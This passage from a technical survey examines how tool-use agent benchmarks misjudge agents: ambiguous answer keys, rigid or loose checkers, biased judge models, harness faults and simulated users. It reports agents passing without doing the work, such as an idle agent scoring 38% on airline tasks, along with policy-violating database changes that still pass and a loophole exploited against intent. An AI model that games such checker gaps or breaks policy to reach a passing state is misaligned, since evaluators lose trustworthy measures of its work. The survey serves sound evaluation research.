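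Yano and colleagues repaired ambiguous tasks by making the request more specific, so that only one outcome was correct. Cuadron and colleagues did the same for many tasks, but for a few they changed the answer key to accept several outcomes. In one of these, three people travel in business class. The old key accepted only a booking with no checked bags, while the new key accepts a total of 0, 3, 6 or 9.

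Accepting more outcomes keeps the request natural, but someone has to decide which ones count as correct. If the customer never mentioned luggage, accepting a booking with nine bags means interpreting the request loosely. A more specific request avoids that judgment, but the agent no longer has to notice missing details.

### How far lists of accepted values help

With BFCL's lists of accepted values, a key for the calendar task could look like this:

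```json
{"create_event": {
  "title": ["Project review"],
  "date": ["2027-03-04", "03/04/2027"],
  "start_time": ["15:00", "20:00"],
  "duration": [2, 120]
}}
```

This format is compact: six values for the three ambiguous arguments cover all eight calls, and one more entry for a third date format would raise the total to 12. But free text can be worded in unlimited ways, and the key above rejects both "March 4, 2027" as a date and "Project Review Meeting" as a title.

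The format has a less obvious weakness, which is that it treats the arguments as independent. Suppose the meeting starts at 9 pm in New York. In UTC, that is 02:00 on March 5. A key that allows both time zones has to list both dates and both times:

```json
"date": ["2027-03-04", "2027-03-05"],
"start_time": ["21:00", "02:00"]
```

This key also accepts March 4 at 02:00 and March 5 at 21:00. Each of those calls is wrong by several hours or by a day, whichever time zone the tool uses. A key that listed complete calls would exclude them but would be much longer.

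Lists and objects cause further trouble. Agarwal and colleagues report that BFCL's checker always reads the outermost list in a key as a set of alternatives. In one of their examples, a function finds the elements that several lists have in common:

```json
"arrays": [[1,2,3,4,5], [2,3,4,6,7], [2,3,8,9,10]]
```

The model's call and the key both contained exactly these values. But the checker treated the three short lists in the key as alternative answers, so it failed the model for supplying all three together. Agarwal and colleagues changed the checker to use the schema to determine whether the parameter is a list of lists.

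According to BFCL's own description, its keys wrap every value in a list. Another pair of brackets around the whole example should therefore also have solved the problem, because the key would then contain one alternative, a list of three lists. This suggests that the fault lies partly in keys that come from other datasets and lack the extra brackets.

The checker had no entry for "object", the standard name of the type, so it stopped with an error on objects and rejected even a call identical to the key. It also compared lists in order. A search for books with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery" failed because the key listed them in the opposite order.

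These limits have affected BFCL's own tasks much less than tasks from elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-chat on several datasets and scored the same outputs with BFCL's checker and with a more tolerant one of their own. On 2,351 single-turn BFCL tasks, the tolerant checker accepted 67 calls that BFCL's rejected, and accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.7%. On xLAM-60K, a Salesforce dataset of 60,000 examples, accuracy rose from 17.4% to 82.3%. The BFCL team wrote its keys to suit its checker, while most other datasets store only one version of each call. Anyone who uses the checker on another dataset therefore has to add the missing alternatives.

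Making a checker more tolerant can lead it to accept wrong calls. One call that Agarwal and colleagues wanted to accept gave a birth date as "1990-05-15T00:00:00", while the key had the same text with a final "Z". They argue that both denote the same instant, but the "Z" stands for UTC, and the time without it has no stated zone. This hardly matters for a birth date, but in the calendar task, a checker that ignores the "Z" would treat 3 pm in New York and 3 pm UTC as the same time, although they are five hours apart.

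### The Java and JavaScript tasks

In *Granite-Function Calling Model*, a paper on an IBM model, Abdelaziz, Basu and colleagues (2024) raised an early complaint about the Java and JavaScript tasks in BFCL, which then had about 1,700 tasks in total. They questioned how well these tasks measured a model's grasp of each language's syntax, such as how a program creates an object. They gave no examples or counts, and their own model was tied for fourth place on the leaderboard.

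Later code gives some support to their concern. Llama Stack's *feat*, a code change that added the third version of BFCL to Meta's toolkit for running language models, includes a parser for each language. Java and JavaScript programmers normally identify arguments by position, as in `copyFile(source, target)`. The parser instead requires a Python-style name with each value, as in `copyFile(from=source, to=target)`. It stops with an error when given two variables without argument names, and it ignores text and numbers without them, so a model that writes ordinary Java can fail.

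If the prompt explains the required format, the model doesn't have to guess it. But the task then tests whether the model can follow formatting instructions, and shows little about its knowledge of Java.

### When the key expects no call

Some BFCL tasks offer only irrelevant tools, and the correct result is no function call at all. Patil and colleagues include this ability to abstain among the things the suite evaluates. It matters in practice, because an agent that always calls something will sometimes do harm. But relevance is a matter of degree. Consider the request "Find out about traffic laws in Texas" with this tool:

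```json
{
  "name": "lawsuit_search",
  "description": "Searches court cases by topic and state",
  "parameters": {
    "topic": {"type": "string"},
    "state": {"type": "string"}
  }
}
```

The argument for making no call is that the tool searches lawsuits, not laws, so it cannot return what the user asked for. But a call is also defensible, because court decisions quote and explain traffic laws and a search doesn't alter any data. A human assistant with no other source might well start with that search and then tell the user what was missing.

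If the tool required the name of a company being sued, a call would clearly be an error because the agent would have to invent the name. With the schema above, a call is reasonable if the task is meant to test whether the tool could help, and "no call" is the right label only if the task is meant to test whether the tool can fully answer the request.

A longer list of accepted values cannot fix such a label, because the checker tests only whether the model made a call. Llama Stack's version of the scoring code counts any output it cannot parse as "no call". A written refusal therefore passes, as it should, but so does an attempt to call `lawsuit_search` with a missing parenthesis. In a companion category, where the model is supposed to make a call, any call the code can parse passes, even if the tool or arguments are wrong.

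Disputed labels also make the category's scores hard to interpret. In the June 2024 ranking that Abdelaziz and colleagues reproduce, a GPT-4 model scored 91% on matching calls to the key and 70% on recognizing irrelevant tools. The gap may be because the model called tools too readily, or because some of the tools labeled irrelevant were useful. Only a review of the individual tasks could show which explanation is right.

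Greenstein and colleagues create no-call examples whose labels are harder to dispute. Some are remarks that no tool could serve, such as "How are you?". For others, the program writes a complete call and then leaves a required value out of the request, as in "Book a flight leaving Paris tomorrow". The agent would have to make up a destination. The no-call label is still wrong if an earlier message or a user profile supplies the destination, but the author can check for that.

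### Is ambiguity a fair test?

One objection to these repairs is that handling ambiguity is part of the skill an agent needs. Real users forget to say which card they want to use, and tools often have poor documentation. A benchmark in which every request is complete could overrate an agent that never notices missing information.

In their corrections to ConFETTI, Agarwal and colleagues added the missing years. They also added "in California" to one request because the key assumed that state. The revised requests are fairer, but they no longer test whether a model notices that information is missing.

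The objection holds only if a better agent can do better on the task, either by asking or by inferring the right choice from what it can see. Otherwise careful and careless agents are equally likely to pass, and the task only adds noise to the score.

Many tasks give no credit for asking for clarification. A single-turn BFCL task ends with the model's first response, and the scripted user in the multi-turn tasks never replies. In ConFETTI, a model that asked which year the customer meant would also have failed. In τ-bench, the agent can ask and the simulated user will reply. But if the script mentions only "the credit card", the simulated user has to make up an answer, and the final database may still not match the answer key.

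An agent needs some evidence to infer a missing detail. If the calendar assistant could list existing events and saw an entry with the date "2027-03-01" and a duration of 60, it could copy the date format and reasonably conclude that durations are in minutes. The vague schema would then be a fair test of a real skill, checking existing entries before writing new ones. A missing year is no problem if the task states today's date, since a customer who wants to fly on December 25 almost certainly means the next one.

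Error messages can also help agents correct their calls. Agarwal and colleagues ran BFCL's multi-turn tasks with tools that respond, and found that between 12% and 45% of each model's correct turns included at least one failed call. Most of these figures may overstate recovery, because the test setup kept seven of the eight models calling tools long after they could have stopped. Kimi-K2.5, the exception, ended nearly all its turns by itself, and 17.5% of its correct turns included a failed call. Not all of those failures came from vague schemas, but they show that agents can recover when a tool rejects a call. An agent gets no error to respond to if the tool accepts a mistaken call and, for example, books a two-minute meeting.

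A shared convention also provides some evidence, though it is weaker. Software commonly writes the year first in dates, so a model that does this by default will be right more often with real tools. The argument gets weaker as the alternatives become more evenly matched, and an agent can't use a convention to determine which of two credit cards a customer prefers. The same reasoning applies to coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where a hidden test can enforce a requirement that is missing from the problem description.

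A task author who wants to test how agents handle ambiguity can script the answer to a clarifying question. The card task would need one more line in the customer's script, stating which card to name if the agent asks. An agent that asks could then pass every time, while one that guesses would pass about half the time.

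## When does the checker reject correct work or accept failure?

A checker decides whether the agent's result matches the answer key. It may compare function calls, compare the final state of a database, search the reply for certain text, or use a language model to judge the match. All of these methods sometimes fail an agent that did the job and pass one that didn't, even when the request is clear and the answer key is right.

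### How often checkers and experts disagree

Vaghasiya and colleagues measured checker errors in four benchmarks. BFCL and τ²-bench check work mainly with programs, while MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench use models as judges. The last two test agents on tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software.

Three experts reviewed the full trajectories of 496 attempts, one per task, and settled any disagreements among themselves. Their verdict differed from the benchmark's in 92 cases, or 18.5%.

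| Benchmark | Checker | Agent | Tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Database comparison and assertions about the conversation | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Model that judges individual claims | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of calls and simulated state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model that judges the whole attempt | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

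Vaghasiya and colleagues break the errors down by direction only for τ²-bench, where they found eight false negatives and three false positives.

These figures are a poor guide to which kind of checker is best. The tasks differ, and the team ran only one agent on each benchmark. The choice of agent matters because a false negative can occur only when the agent succeeds, and a false positive only when it fails. Suppose an agent succeeds on a share *s* of the tasks, and the checker rejects a share $f_n$ of correct attempts and accepts a share $f_p$ of failed ones. The checker's error rate is then

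$$E = s f_n + (1 - s) f_p$$

A checker that rejects 10% of correct attempts and accepts 30% of failed ones is wrong on 12% of tasks when the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and on 20% when the agent succeeds 50% of the time.

The experts' verdicts are also uncertain. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task for all three experts combined, and Vaghasiya and colleagues do not report how often the three initially agreed. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) and a colleague independently labeled 120 attempts at τ²-bench tasks and disagreed in 16% of them about whether the agent had handled the request correctly. Competent reviewers may also disagree about some of the 92 cases.

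Vaghasiya and colleagues also propose their own benchmark, so they have an interest in finding faults in existing ones. They plan to release their trajectories, which would let others check the verdicts.

### Comparing function calls

As the BFCL examples showed, a checker that compares calls can reject a call that does the same thing as the one in the answer key. It can also accept a wrong call if it compares too little.

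Both errors occur in the scoring program that Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, wrote to test judging models. Their benchmark has 3,808 synthetic requests in a format similar to BFCL's. For each call, the program compares the names of the arguments with those in the key:

- If the names are the same, the call scores 1.
- If the call has all the expected names and some extra ones, it scores 0.5.
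- If an expected name is missing, it scores 0.

A human annotator checked the program's scores on 120 hard requests and agreed with only 82.5% of its argument scores. The annotator accepted extra arguments that the schema allows, while the program deducted half a point for them. The program also never compares the arguments' values, so an agent that books a flight to Paris when the user asked for Rome gets full marks for the call.

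The program also scores the order of the calls, position by position. Suppose the key contains `find_customer`, `list_orders` and `cancel_order`, and the agent looks up today's date before making the same three calls. Every call is one place too late, so the agent scores 0 for order. Such cases were probably rare, since the annotator agreed with at least 92.5% of the program's scores on every measure except arguments. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) nonetheless lists overly rigid grading of an agent's path among the common causes of misleading scores.

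### Comparing the final state

A checker that compares final states lets the agent take any route to the right result, but it still has to determine which differences between two states matter.

Vaghasiya and colleagues looked more closely at 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks, of which the agent failed 25. In five of these failures, the agent made no call in a turn that required one. In the other 20, the agent's final state did not match the expected one. Some of these mismatches were real failures, such as omitting a required action. Others came from differences in punctuation or in parts of the state unrelated to the request. Sometimes the checker compared a whole object when only a few of its fields mattered, or ended the conversation before the agent could correct a mistake in a later turn. The paper does not give a number for each kind, so it is unclear how many of the 20 verdicts were wrong.

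Ignoring more of the state would prevent some of these false negatives but would let harmful side effects through. An agent that cancels the right order but also deletes the customer's address should fail. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues therefore recommends also checking parts of the state that are irrelevant to the task. To avoid both errors, a task's author has to decide which fields may vary, such as the wording of a note, and which must stay the same.

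Agents can also find a solution the task's author never considered. El Filali and Bedar describe a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to get the customer what they wanted, and was graded as failing. Whether that grade was wrong depends on whether the airline would want its staff to use the loophole. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the developers of τ³-bench decided this differently in two airline tasks that depend on the same policy clause. The revised version of one permits a workaround, while the revised version of the other requires the agent to refuse it. The developers made these decisions in the individual tasks and did not change the policy.

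False positives arise when an agent breaks a rule but still reaches the right final state. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined 1,368 attempts at τ²-bench's retail tasks for violations of two rules that the checker does not test. One rule locks an order once the agent has changed its items. In three attempts, the agent changed the items and then, in a later turn, the delivery address. The address tool accepted the change, the final database matched the answer key, and all three attempts received full marks. Three cases are few, but the policy contains many other rules. In the airline domain, a study by Rabinovich and colleagues, cited by Im, found that between 8% and 17% of the calls that changed data violated the policy even though the final state was correct.

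### Passing without doing anything

Comparing final states is least reliable when the correct result is no change. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that ends every conversation immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench (about 19) and 6% of the retail tasks (about 7). An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% in the airline domain, so it must have failed some of the tasks that the idle agent passed, presumably by making changes that the policy forbids.

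The idle agent behaves the same way in every trial, so its pass^k score stays at 38% for any *k*, while a real agent's score falls as *k* rises.

An agent that looks up the fare, reads the rule and politely refuses the change deserves to pass, so the 38% of airline tasks that a trivial agent passes don't always give false positives. The checker gives both agents the same result. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish a trivial agent's score next to the others, so that readers can see how much of a score requires no skill. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* reports that τ³-bench has since changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, so the 38% may also be out of date.

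The same weakness explains why an agent passed Task 10 in τ²-bench after transferring a customer to a human instead of returning two orders. Vaghasiya and colleagues count this pass as a false positive but don't explain why the answer key omits a return. The key is wrong if the policy allowed the returns, but if the policy forbade them, the transfer may have been right and the pass correct. The experts judged attempts by whether the user's objective had been achieved, which doesn't work for tasks where the customer should not get what they ask for.

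### Searching the reply for text

Some tasks also require certain text in the agent's reply. In principle this stops an idle agent from passing, but some of the required strings are very easy to produce. Zhu and colleagues cite a task that requires only "4", so a reply containing "14" or "2024" would pass.

A second agent, which outputs all the data it can find, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, only slightly more than the idle agent. The additional passes came from a few tasks in which the database should stay unchanged and the answer must include text found in it.

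A text search also doesn't check what the text means. In the Mei Davis task, the reply must contain "54.04" and "41.64", the amounts she would save with the return and the exchange. An agent that returned the bottle would still pass if it swapped the two amounts or wrote "You will not save $54.04".

Text searches produce false negatives when the agent states the right fact in a different form, such as "54 dollars and 4 cents". Zhu and colleagues credit τ-bench with using short strings that still match after most changes of wording. But shorter strings are more likely to appear by accident. The search also requires the expected number even when that number is wrong, as with the "1628" in Task 7.

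### What judging models miss

A judging model can treat "54 dollars and 4 cents" as equal to "$54.04" and accept a solution that nobody foresaw, so benchmarks use one when a task has many good answers or depends on live data. Its accuracy depends on what it can read and how strict its instructions are.

In MCP-Atlas, the judge never reads the function calls. According to Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, the judge receives the request, the agent's final answer and one factual claim that the answer should contain. It decides whether the answer covers the claim fully (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and then repeats this for each of the other claims. The agent passes if the average is at least 0.75:

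$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \geq 0.75$$

An agent can get one of four claims completely wrong and still pass, but one wrong claim out of three lowers its average to 0.67 and it fails. An agent can also pass without using a tool if it remembers or guesses the facts, or fail after doing all the work if its summary omits details.

The judge in *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) treats specific external data in the answer as proof that the agent used a tool. This rule works for a current stock price but not for a fact the model already knew from training.

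Judges can also accept replies they should reject. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, includes some tasks that have no possible answer, and Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepted an empty reply to these as correct.

A judge that reads the whole conversation may still pass failed attempts. Im compared several judges with τ²-bench's own checker, using 2,160 attempts at airline and retail tasks. The basic judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had the messages and tool calls but not the answer key or the policy. When run twice, it gave the same verdict on 98.2% of attempts, but it agreed with the benchmark's checker on only 56.2%. It also passed 92.3% of the attempts that the checker had failed.

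The 120 attempts with human labels show that most of these extra passes were mistakes. Im weighted the labels to represent the full set and estimated that the judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all attempts and wrongly failed 1.8%. By the same estimate, the benchmark's checker wrongly passed 7.0% and wrongly failed 11.2%.

The labeled sample included 11 attempts in which the agent had changed data against the rules, for example by canceling a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel. It also included 55 attempts that the annotators considered correct in every respect. Im gave both groups to stronger judges too:

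| Checker | Agreement with annotators on the task | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct attempts failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| τ²-bench's own checker | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

The weaker judges passed almost any conversation that ended politely, even when given the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol was more accurate without the policy. With it, the model caught every forbidden change but rejected most of the correct work. Some of those 40 rejections may reflect a different standard rather than a misjudgment. The annotators had agreed to overlook missteps that the agent later corrected if the final state complied with the policy, but a judge with the full policy may have counted them against the agent.

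Missing evidence can also make a judging model too strict. In another part of the study, a model had to approve each change before the agent could make it. In one retail attempt, this model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status appeared at character 950 of the tool's output, but Im's software passed on only the first 800 characters of each message.

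El Filali and Bedar list several known biases of judging models, including preferences for long answers, assertive answers and answers from the judge's own model family. These biases could affect any verdict that depends on how convincing a reply is.

Giving a judge the answer key does not always make it more accurate. Verma and colleagues compared six judges' scores with those of their scoring program. Access to the key brought some judges closer to the program, but it lowered GPT-5.4's agreement by 1.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Verma and colleagues attribute these drops to anchoring, in which the two models penalized call sequences that would have worked but differed from the key's.

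In a further test, Verma and colleagues gave the judges a key from a different task. On medium and hard requests, Gemini's agreement was exactly as high as with the right key. This suggests that having any key at all made Gemini stricter. Verma and colleagues take the result as confirmation of anchoring, but a judge that followed the key closely should have done much worse with a wrong one. Without a key, the choice of judge made little difference on hard requests. For calls by Llama-3.3-70B, all six judges scored between 83.3% and 84.6% for agreement with the program, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses.

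Judges with a narrow job get better results. In *LiveMCP-101* (2025), the judge mainly has to allow for differences in format between the agent's result and a reference. Its agreement with experts exceeded 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the experts used the same criteria and instructions as the judge. Such a study can show that a model applies the criteria as a person would, but a mistake in the criteria would mislead both.

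### Why LiveMCPBench scores vary

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 95 everyday tasks, many of which depend on changing information such as news or stock prices. Because fixed answers would soon be out of date, each task has a set of conditions, called "key points", that a successful attempt must meet. In the original design, people checked these points in advance and the model DeepSeek-V3 judged each trajectory against them. On attempts by Claude models, its verdicts matched those of human annotators about 79% to 81% of the time.

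Vaghasiya and colleagues instead used the default scorer in the evaluation software OpenBench. It has a model write new key points in every run, uses the human-written steps only if that fails, and has GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They ran the whole benchmark 23 times without changing the configuration, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The difference between two runs of the same agent would therefore have a standard deviation of about 7.6 points (5.4 × √2).

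The agent's attempts, the key points and the judge's verdicts all changed from run to run, and the study does not separate their effects. The verdicts probably varied least, since Im found that the same model almost always repeated its verdict when given the same conversation and instructions. Mo and colleagues found that most judges agreed with people more often when a model had written the key points, so new points are not necessarily worse than old ones. But if one run's points are stricter than another's, the same attempt can pass in one run and fail in the other.

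A rough calculation suggests that something else may also have been at work. If each of the 95 tasks had an independent 69.4% chance of passing, the score's standard deviation would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{95}} \approx 4.7 \text{ points}$$

Any task that always passed or always failed would make the expected spread smaller. The observed spread of 5.4 points may therefore mean that a problem, such as a tool server being down, affected many tasks at once in some runs, although with 23 runs the excess could be chance. Vaghasiya and colleagues suggest measuring how much the scoring contributes by repeatedly judging one fixed set of trajectories, both with fixed key points and with new ones.

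### Checking the state first and using a judge second

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of checker in a benchmark called Tool-Veritas. After each turn, a program checks that the state of the environment meets every condition on a list, while the rest of the state can vary. If a user asks the agent to move her dentist appointment and tell her husband, the conditions might be that the appointment is on the calendar at the new time, that the old entry is gone and that her husband has received a message.

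A model judges only what a program cannot test reliably, such as whether the agent explained the change clearly. The model can fail an attempt that passed all the program's checks, but it cannot pass one that failed them, so a fluent reply is not enough if the agent never made the change. An agent whose call produces an error gets a limited chance to correct it, and the benchmark records successes after a correction separately.

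The team ran six models on 70 tasks each and compared the benchmark's 420 verdicts with an expert's. They agreed in 401 cases, or 95.5%. In the other 19, the benchmark rejected an attempt that the expert considered successful. It accepted none of the 55 attempts that the expert rejected.

This is better than the 69% to 90% agreement in the audit, but the comparison favors Tool-Veritas. Its tasks were easier for the models, and the expert judged 365 of the 420 attempts successful. A checker that passed every attempt would therefore have agreed with the expert 87% of the time. The team that designed the benchmark also chose the tasks and organized the review.

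The results also mostly support the state conditions rather than the combination of conditions and judge. Of the 348 attempts that met all the conditions, the judge rejected only two. At least 17 of the 19 errors must therefore have come from conditions that were too strict. These errors did not affect all models equally. The expert counted 64 successes each for GPT-4o-mini and GLM-5, but the benchmark counted 58 and 62.

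*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence differently. A program lists how the final database differs from the expected one, and the judge decides whether each difference violates the task's completion criteria. This could avoid some errors caused by overly strict conditions, since the judge can accept a harmless difference. But the judge can also accept a harmful one, which Tool-Veritas's rules prevent.

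State conditions can also be too loose. Im tested a simple check that passes an attempt if the agent changed data when the task called for a change, or changed nothing when it didn't. This check agreed with the annotators on 76.6% of attempts, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also caught all 11 forbidden changes, but this was inevitable because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none. The check wrongly passed 21.6% of all attempts. It missed 29 of the 53 attempts in which the annotators disagreed with the agent's decision to change data or leave it alone. In 25 of those 29, the agent had made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

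## How do the harness, the environment and the simulated user distort results?

Before a checker grades an agent's work, that work passes through a model server, a parser, a set of tools and often a simulated customer. A fault in any of these can affect the score as if it were the agent's own.

### One function call, step by step

Suppose a customer-service agent wants to cancel an order. Its function call goes through seven steps before it counts towards a score:

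1. A prompt template turns the conversation and the tool schemas into the text format that the model saw in training. With a different format, a capable model may write calls that the later steps can't recognize.
2. A model server runs the model on this text. It may reject a valid schema or cut off a long reply.
3. A call parser looks for a function call in the model's output and converts it into structured data. If it misses the call, the harness receives plain text or an empty reply.
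4. The tool executes the call. It may be down, or it may accept only values that its description doesn't mention.
5. The error handling determines what the agent learns about a problem. A clear message lets it correct the call, while a crash ends the attempt.
6. The retry rules determine whether the harness tries again, and how often.
7. The aggregation turns all the attempts into one score. It has to count, drop or separately report those that broke off.

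El Filali and Bedar warn that even small details in the first step, such as the spacing between tokens, can change a model's performance considerably.

A stray instruction in the prompt can also distort results. τ-bench tells the agent to generate "valid JSON only", although its messages to the customer should be ordinary text and JSON is the notation for function calls. Yano and colleagues kept this line in J-tau, their Japanese version. In Japanese, Kimi-K3 often followed it and replied to customers in JSON, which made the attempt fail. When the researchers removed the line, Kimi-K3's telecom score rose from 67.0% to 84.8%, while no other model's score changed by more than 6.4 points. The line had done Kimi-K3 little harm in English, where it scored 88.9%.

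### The same model on different servers

Many companies host open-weight models, and the same model can behave differently on each host. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, therefore tests outside hosts. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company's function-calling test measures how consistently the model calls a tool and how many of its calls fit the schema.

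In November 2025 results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 function calls through Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 through its Turbo service and 1,703 through the host Fireworks. All of the calls fit their schemas. Sampling was random, so some variation is normal, and the 26-call difference between Moonshot's own services gives a rough idea of how much. The model made 255 fewer calls (13%) through Fireworks than through the standard service. Checking only whether calls fit their schemas would have missed this shortfall, but an agent that doesn't call a tool when it should will usually fail the task.

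Anyone who runs the model on their own server faces the same problem. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes debugging Kimi K2's function calls on vLLM, an open-source model server. The goal was to match Moonshot's own service, which had handled thousands of calls without a schema error.

Even the developer's service can have faults. *Tool Calling Specification Violation on Moonshot API*, a post on Moonshot's forum by a developer of the coding tool Kilocode, reports that the service rejected schemas containing "boolean", the standard type for true-or-false values. A benchmark with a boolean parameter in its tools would have failed before the model wrote anything.

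A host can also report a model's error as a server error. A thread on the forum of the host Groq, *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, shows a garbled call from a Kimi model, with a doubled opening marker and a stray Spanish word. The user's program received an error message from the server instead of a reply. A Groq representative later explained that the parser had become "more aggressive" in detecting failed calls, and that users could retry after such an error.

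This is convenient for product developers, but in a benchmark it means the harness receives the agent's mistake as a server error. If the harness retries server errors, the agent gets another chance that it would not get after an ordinary mistake.

### Failed trials that τ-bench left out

Yano and colleagues found a fault in τ-bench's harness, which treated empty replies and function calls with malformed JSON as infrastructure errors. It retried the trial up to three times and, if the error persisted, left the trial out of the score.

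They corrected the rule so that these errors count as failures if the agent caused them. If the simulated user caused them, the harness discards the trial. The correction moved a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from the best airline score of the eleven models they compared (93.3%) to the worst (28.7%).

The empty replies explain only part of this gap of 64.6 points. Yano and colleagues report how many trials ended in one, which makes it possible to reconstruct the rest:

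| Qwen3.5-4B | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 150 | 342 | 342 |
| Trials that ended in an empty reply | 75 | 56 | 38 |
| Score under the old rule | 93.3% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| Passes that would give this score without the empty trials | 70 of 75 | 244 of 286 | 300 of 304 |
| The same passes as a share of all trials | 46.7% | 71.3% | 87.7% |
| Score under the corrected rule | 28.7% | 50.9% | 52.0% |

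If trials with empty replies are excluded, a whole number of passes reproduces the old score to the decimal in all three domains. This suggests that the old scores left out those trials and no others. Counting them as failures would lower the airline score to 46.7%, still 18 points above the corrected score. In telecom, it would remove only 11 of the 46.7 points.

The retries probably account for most of the remainder. Suppose a model hits an error in half of its attempts and passes the rest, so it should score 50%. With three retries, only one trial in 16 (0.5^4) ends in an error, and the harness drops that trial, so the reported score is 100%. Counting the dropped trials as failures would lower the score only to about 94%, because successful retries have already replaced most of the errors.

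Chance also affects the score differences, because the two rules were applied to separate runs. Kimi-K3's airline score was 7.3 points higher under the corrected rule, although a stricter rule cannot itself raise a score. Strong models' scores changed little beyond this random variation. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went from 85.3% to 87.3% on airline tasks and from 84.5% to 81.3% on retail. The old rule mainly helped models that often produce broken output, including Qwen3.5-9B, whose telecom score fell from 96.5% to 80.1%.

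Counting every empty reply against the agent can be unfair too, since a server or parser can cause one. But leaving out trials makes a score hard to interpret. If a share *m* of the trials has no verdict and the score on the others is *s*, the score on all trials could be anywhere in this range:

$$s(1-m) \leq S \leq s(1-m) + m$$

With the 75 airline trials missing, the score could be anywhere from 46.7% to 96.7%. The uncertainty is much smaller when few results are missing. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. The other 23 leave an uncertainty of 4.6 points, which is still more than the gap between many models ranked next to each other.

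### Ungraded attempts that HAL counted as failures

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) compared two scaffolds from HAL, Princeton's leaderboard, on τ-bench's airline tasks. A scaffold is the part of the harness that prompts the model, passes on its calls and controls when the run stops. The Tool-Calling scaffold is specific to τ-bench, while the Generalist scaffold is used for many benchmarks. On the 41 tasks whose answer key involves reading or changing the database, the Generalist scaffold scored 13 points lower across nine models.

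τ-bench grades a conversation only once it has formally ended. Either the agent must call a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated user must reply with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit without either happening, and HAL recorded a score of zero. The harness had graded 98% of the Tool-Calling attempts but only 51% of the Generalist's.

Liu replayed the recorded calls and applied τ-bench's own rule to the ungraded attempts. The Generalist's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. However, most of the gain came from tasks that only required looking something up, which τ-bench passes whenever the database stays unchanged. On tasks that required a database change, the Generalist's rate rose from 28% to 33%. This gain is more convincing because all 23 newly passing attempts contained the required change.

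In a related fault, HAL's archived trajectories recorded actions from the answer key as the agent's own. This happened because τ-bench computes the expected state by replaying the answer key in the same environment that the agent used. Liu found replayed actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of those, the agent had made no calls, but the record showed the complete answer key. Someone auditing the benchmark from these records could easily credit the agent with work it never did.

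HAL's maintainers reproduced both findings and added notices to the leaderboard in October 2026. They now describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound, but the archived files and published numbers are unchanged.

### Failures caused by the simulated user or the tools

Yano and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol find the cause of each failure, and it often attributed the failure to the simulated user. The table shows its verdicts on 342 retail trials per row. J-tau gives the simulated user its general guidelines in Japanese, and a variant gives them in English. The third version is the machine-translated one with the mismatched tool descriptions.

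| Agent | Version | Passed | Agent's fault | Simulated user's fault | Benchmark's fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | J-tau | 279 | 23 | 36 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | J-tau, English guidelines | 305 | 18 | 12 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Machine-translated | 256 | 18 | 14 | 54 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | J-tau | 291 | 29 | 16 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | J-tau, English guidelines | 299 | 23 | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Machine-translated | 236 | 36 | 14 | 56 |

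In J-tau, the simulated user caused more of GLM-5.2's failures than GLM-5.2 did, most often by ending the conversation before the agent had finished. The rule about when to stop appears only in the simulated user's guidelines, which it apparently followed less faithfully in Japanese. With English guidelines, GLM-5.2's pass rate rose from 81.6% to 89.2% on the same tasks.

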